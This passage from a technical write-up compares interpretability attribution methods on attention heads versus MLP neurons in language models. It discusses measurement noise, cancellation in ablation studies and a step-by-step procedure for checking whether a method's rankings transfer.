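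On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, RelP's CPR was 0.25, about the same as a random ranking's. When Arora and colleagues let credit pass through the queries and keys instead of freezing the attention weights, the CPR rose to 1.41. In Gemma 2 2B, the same change raised it from 0.64 to 1.57.

So the frozen attention weights seem to explain much of the failure in those two models. They don't explain all of it, because in Llama 3.1 8B the change lowered the CPR from 1.11 to 0.41, and in Qwen 2.5 it made no difference.

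It is less clear that RelP is better than integrated gradients on neurons in general. MIB+ has no neuron scores for RelP. AttnLRP, a closely related method, had a slightly higher CPR on neurons than integrated gradients but was less compact, including on all four agreement tasks. RelP and AttnLRP handle attention differently, so this does not contradict the earlier result, but it is a reason not to extend that result to the whole family of methods.

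A comparison can also depend on settings unrelated to the unit, such as the number of steps in integrated gradients. On heads and blocks, the method had a mean CPR of 0.82 with five steps and 1.30 with ten. On the Mary and John task in Qwen 2.5, its CPR rose from a random-level 0.25 with five steps to 1.37 with ten. Comparing RelP with the five-step version would have shown a much smaller gap between the two methods.

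### Ranking heads and neurons in one list

Another way to test a method is to score heads and neurons together. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) does this with one forward pass, one backward pass and no counterfactual inputs. The method starts from the vector whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the right answer's logit. The backward pass then computes a corresponding vector t for each earlier point in the model. A component's score is the dot product of its output with t, so a neuron that adds (1, 2) to the stream where t = (0.5, −0.1) scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

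The backward pass splits credit in fixed shares. By default, it sends half of a head's credit through its values and a quarter each through its queries and keys. A neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two quantities, and each receives half of the neuron's credit.

Jantsch and colleagues ranked all the heads and MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in one list. They zero-ablated the top of the list in one test and everything except the top in the other, and recorded the right answer's probability as a percentage of its original value. The score is the average percentage when they kept the top minus the average when they removed it. It can exceed 100 because some circuits make the right answer more likely than the full model does.

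| Ranking | Factual statements | Mary and John task |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Heads only, by size of activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Neurons only, by size of activation | 27.2 | 26.7 |
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |

The new method did best on factual statements, but on the Mary and John task, a ranking that used no information about neurons did better than it. A high score in this test therefore doesn't require a good ranking of neurons. Heads have a large influence on the result, although they make up only 0.2% of the joint list of 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons.

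Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores with exact patching, but only for heads. On 200 Mary and John sentences, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but only 0.39 among all 1,024, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was close to arbitrary. This is reasonable evidence that the method works on heads, but the only evidence for neurons is the joint score.

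On the Mary and John task, the default of splitting credit equally suited heads better than neurons. For heads, an equal split between values and attention was the best of those tried. For neurons, sending 90% of the credit through the gate instead of 50% raised the joint score from 87.7 to 153.4, a gain larger than the gap between most of the methods in the table. This was only one task, and Jantsch and colleagues kept the equal split as a general default.

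Their method's advantage also depends on the model. In GPT-2 Large, whose MLPs have no gates, attribution patching scored higher on both tasks, although their method needed fewer components to restore the original probability.

### Neurons with effects too small to measure

The strongest evidence against trusting neuron scores comes from *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, November 2026), a study of pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing its least important parts. Mishra used models that write out their reasoning before they answer maths questions, and measured importance by how much an ablation raised the loss on the reasoning text. A higher loss means that the model assigns the text a lower probability.

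For single MLP neurons, the median effect was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. Mishra estimated the measurement floor, the smallest effect that stands out from numerical error, by changing the model by about as little as a rounding error would. The floor was 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about four times the median effect.

Mishra then split the texts in half, scored the units on each half and compared the two rankings. For single neurons, the rank correlation was 0.059, which is close to chance. Ablating neurons in groups gave more stable results:

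| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The correlation of −0.366 has no obvious interpretation, which suggests that the correlations for small groups are noisy. For groups larger than 100, the correlation stayed above 0.8.

Mishra concludes that researchers should score groups of at least about 100 neurons. But the number 100 may be a fact about the measurements rather than the model. If neurons contribute independently and the measurement error stays the same size, a correlation of r for single neurons implies one of about

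G·r / (1 + (G − 1)·r)

for random groups of G. With r = 0.059 and G = 100, this is 0.86, slightly more than Mishra found. So steady averaging could account for the improvement, without any change in how neurons behave at groups of 100. More text or more exact arithmetic would then allow smaller groups.

#### Is it cancellation?

Mishra also ablated groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's joint effect with the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The sum was negative in all 50 groups tested, which would mean that removing the neurons improves the model's predictions. But ablating them together made the predictions worse in 45 of the 50 groups, and the joint effect was typically about a tenth of the size of the sum.

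A gap between the sum of neurons' separate ablation effects and the effect of ablating them together means either that the neurons interact or that the separate measurements share an error. Mishra describes the gap as cancellation among neurons, but cancellation alone can't produce it, because the sum already includes any cancellation. If one neuron has an effect of +2 and another −2, their sum is 0, and if their effects add, ablating both also gives 0.

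Redundancy is one kind of interaction. It would explain sums close to 0, but not why all 50 were negative.

A small shared error could explain that. Suppose, for illustration, that ablating each neuron really raises the loss by 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the measured loss of the unablated model is too high by 2 × 10⁻⁵. Each separate ablation then shows an effect of −1.8 × 10⁻⁵, and 100 of them add up to −1.8 × 10⁻³. Ablating all 100 neurons together includes the error only once, so the measured effect is 2 × 10⁻⁴ − 2 × 10⁻⁵ = +1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The joint effect and the sum have opposite signs, and the joint effect is a tenth of the size of the sum, as in Mishra's data, even though these neurons don't interact.

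This does not prove that such an error occurred. Mishra also says that the study's estimator for neurons was attribution patching, and reports that it failed a validation test in which its rank correlation with true ablation was 0.65. If the separate effects were gradient estimates, they ignored curvature and could have had the wrong sign. Either way, the 90% figure is weak evidence about how neurons combine. The low agreement between the halves is a more serious problem for single-neuron scores.

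### Small circuits and tiny effects

About 200 neuron nodes were enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. This seems hard to reconcile with effects that nobody can measure, but there are several ways both results could be right.

One explanation is that the top-ranked neurons are very different from the typical neuron. The 200 nodes were less than 0.01% of the candidates, so the median neuron might have no measurable effect on agreement either. Mishra's data support this explanation. Ablating the top-ranked 1% of neurons raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. One percent of the neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter model is about 2,500, so the average effect of a top-ranked neuron is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, nearly three times the floor. This average assumes that the neurons' effects add, and a few neurons could account for most of the total.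 But a ranking that was pure noise could not have separated the top 1% from random groups so clearly.

The measure of behaviour may also matter. Mishra's loss covers a whole passage of reasoning, while the agreement experiments used the logit difference between two verb forms at one position. If a neuron changes the log-probability of one token by 0.01 in a passage of 400 tokens, the average changes by 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly the median Mishra found, even though the effect at that token might be clear. Counterfactual sentences also help, because a neuron with the same value on "parents" and "parent" gets a score of zero, whatever else it does.

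Scoring on uninformative tokens can spoil a ranking of heads as well as a ranking of neurons. Mishra tried scoring heads by the loss on the final answer, with the written reasoning still in the prompt. The reasoning nearly always contains the answer, so the models predicted it with near certainty and the scores carried little information. When Mishra pruned about an eighth of the heads in two models with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower with this ranking than with one based on the reasoning text. The results for two larger models were too variable to show which ranking was better.

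Rounding error could account for some of the noise. Mishra ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Ablation subtracts two nearly equal losses, so the rounding error can be larger than the difference between them. Gradient methods avoid that subtraction by multiplying a change by a slope, though rounding affects them too. For very small effects, "exact" ablation may therefore be noisier than gradient methods. Repeating a few hundred single-neuron ablations in 32-bit arithmetic would show how much of the noise comes from the number format.

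A circuit test ablates many neurons together, so individual neurons in a good circuit may have no measurable effect when ablated alone. One example is the six redundant neurons that control what follows "an" in Llama 3.1 8B.

The existing data support the first of these explanations, the difference between typical and top-ranked neurons, and show that joint effects can be large when single effects are not. They can't separate the effects of the metric, the number format and the task, because the two studies differ in all three and also use different models. Running the agreement sentences and the reasoning texts through one model, with both metrics and both number formats, would separate these effects. Until someone does this, the agreement result is no reason to trust an arbitrary neuron's score, and the pruning result doesn't justify rejecting a small group of neurons that passes a joint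 test.

### How to check transfer

A researcher can check whether a method that works on heads also works on neurons in the same model and task without scoring every neuron exactly. The procedure below takes a few hundred to a few thousand extra forward passes. Each step can fail for a different reason, so it helps to run them in order.

1. **Measure the noise.** Run the model with the ablation code switched on, but replace each value with itself. The loss or logit difference should not change. If it does, the size of the change gives a floor for single effects, and a change that is always in the same direction is an offset that would corrupt any sum.

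2. **Score the units on two separate halves of the data.** Compare the top of the two lists as well as the whole lists. Two random sets of 200 neurons from the 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B would share 0.09 neurons on average, so an overlap of even 20 is far above chance. The correlation over the whole list can be low just because most units do nothing, as with the heads in the test of Layer-wise Target Propagation.

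3. **Ablate a sample exactly.** Take, for example, 100 neurons from the top of the ranking, 100 from the middle and 100 at random from the rest. The top sample reveals false alarms, and the others reveal important neurons that the method missed. Use the same replacement value as for the scores.

4. **Ablate groups together.** Start with the top 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons, and compare each joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. Then keep the top neurons and ablate all the others, which tests whether the method left out anything essential.

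5. **Compare with matched random groups.** Draw many groups of the same size from the same layers and token positions, with activations of similar size. Otherwise the chosen neurons may do more damage only because they are more active or sit in a more sensitive layer.

6. **Repeat the test on new inputs.** Choose the neurons and the method's settings on one set of examples, and measure the effects on another with different words and, if possible, a different sentence structure.

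The sample in step 3 can't replace the joint test in step 4. Even if none of 100 random neurons has a noticeable effect, as many as 3% of neurons could still have one at the usual 95% confidence level, which is almost 14,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating all the low-ranked neurons together tests them in a single run, although opposite effects could still cancel out.

Agreement with exact single ablation does not show that a method builds good circuits. On heads and MLP blocks in MIB, Arora and colleagues found that exact patching had a mean compactness of 0.41, compared with 0.47 for integrated gradients with ten steps, even though exact patching took at least 63,000 forward passes per task. Single ablations can miss redundant units, so step 3 tests only whether individual scores are accurate, and step 4 tests whether the ranking is useful for building a circuit.

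If the two halves disagree but the joint ablation clearly beats the random groups on new inputs, the researcher can make a claim about the group but not about any individual neuron in it. The remedy is more data, a metric closer to the behaviour, or larger groups. If the halves agree but exact ablation doesn't match the scores, the method is reliably measuring something other than the effect of removing a neuron. More data will not help in that case, and the researcher needs a different method or new settings for the same one.

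The researcher should run at least one other method through the same steps, preferably one that needs little compute, such as attribution patching. In MIB+, the method that failed for arithmetic on heads and blocks worked on neurons, and testing only the method that did best on heads would have missed this.
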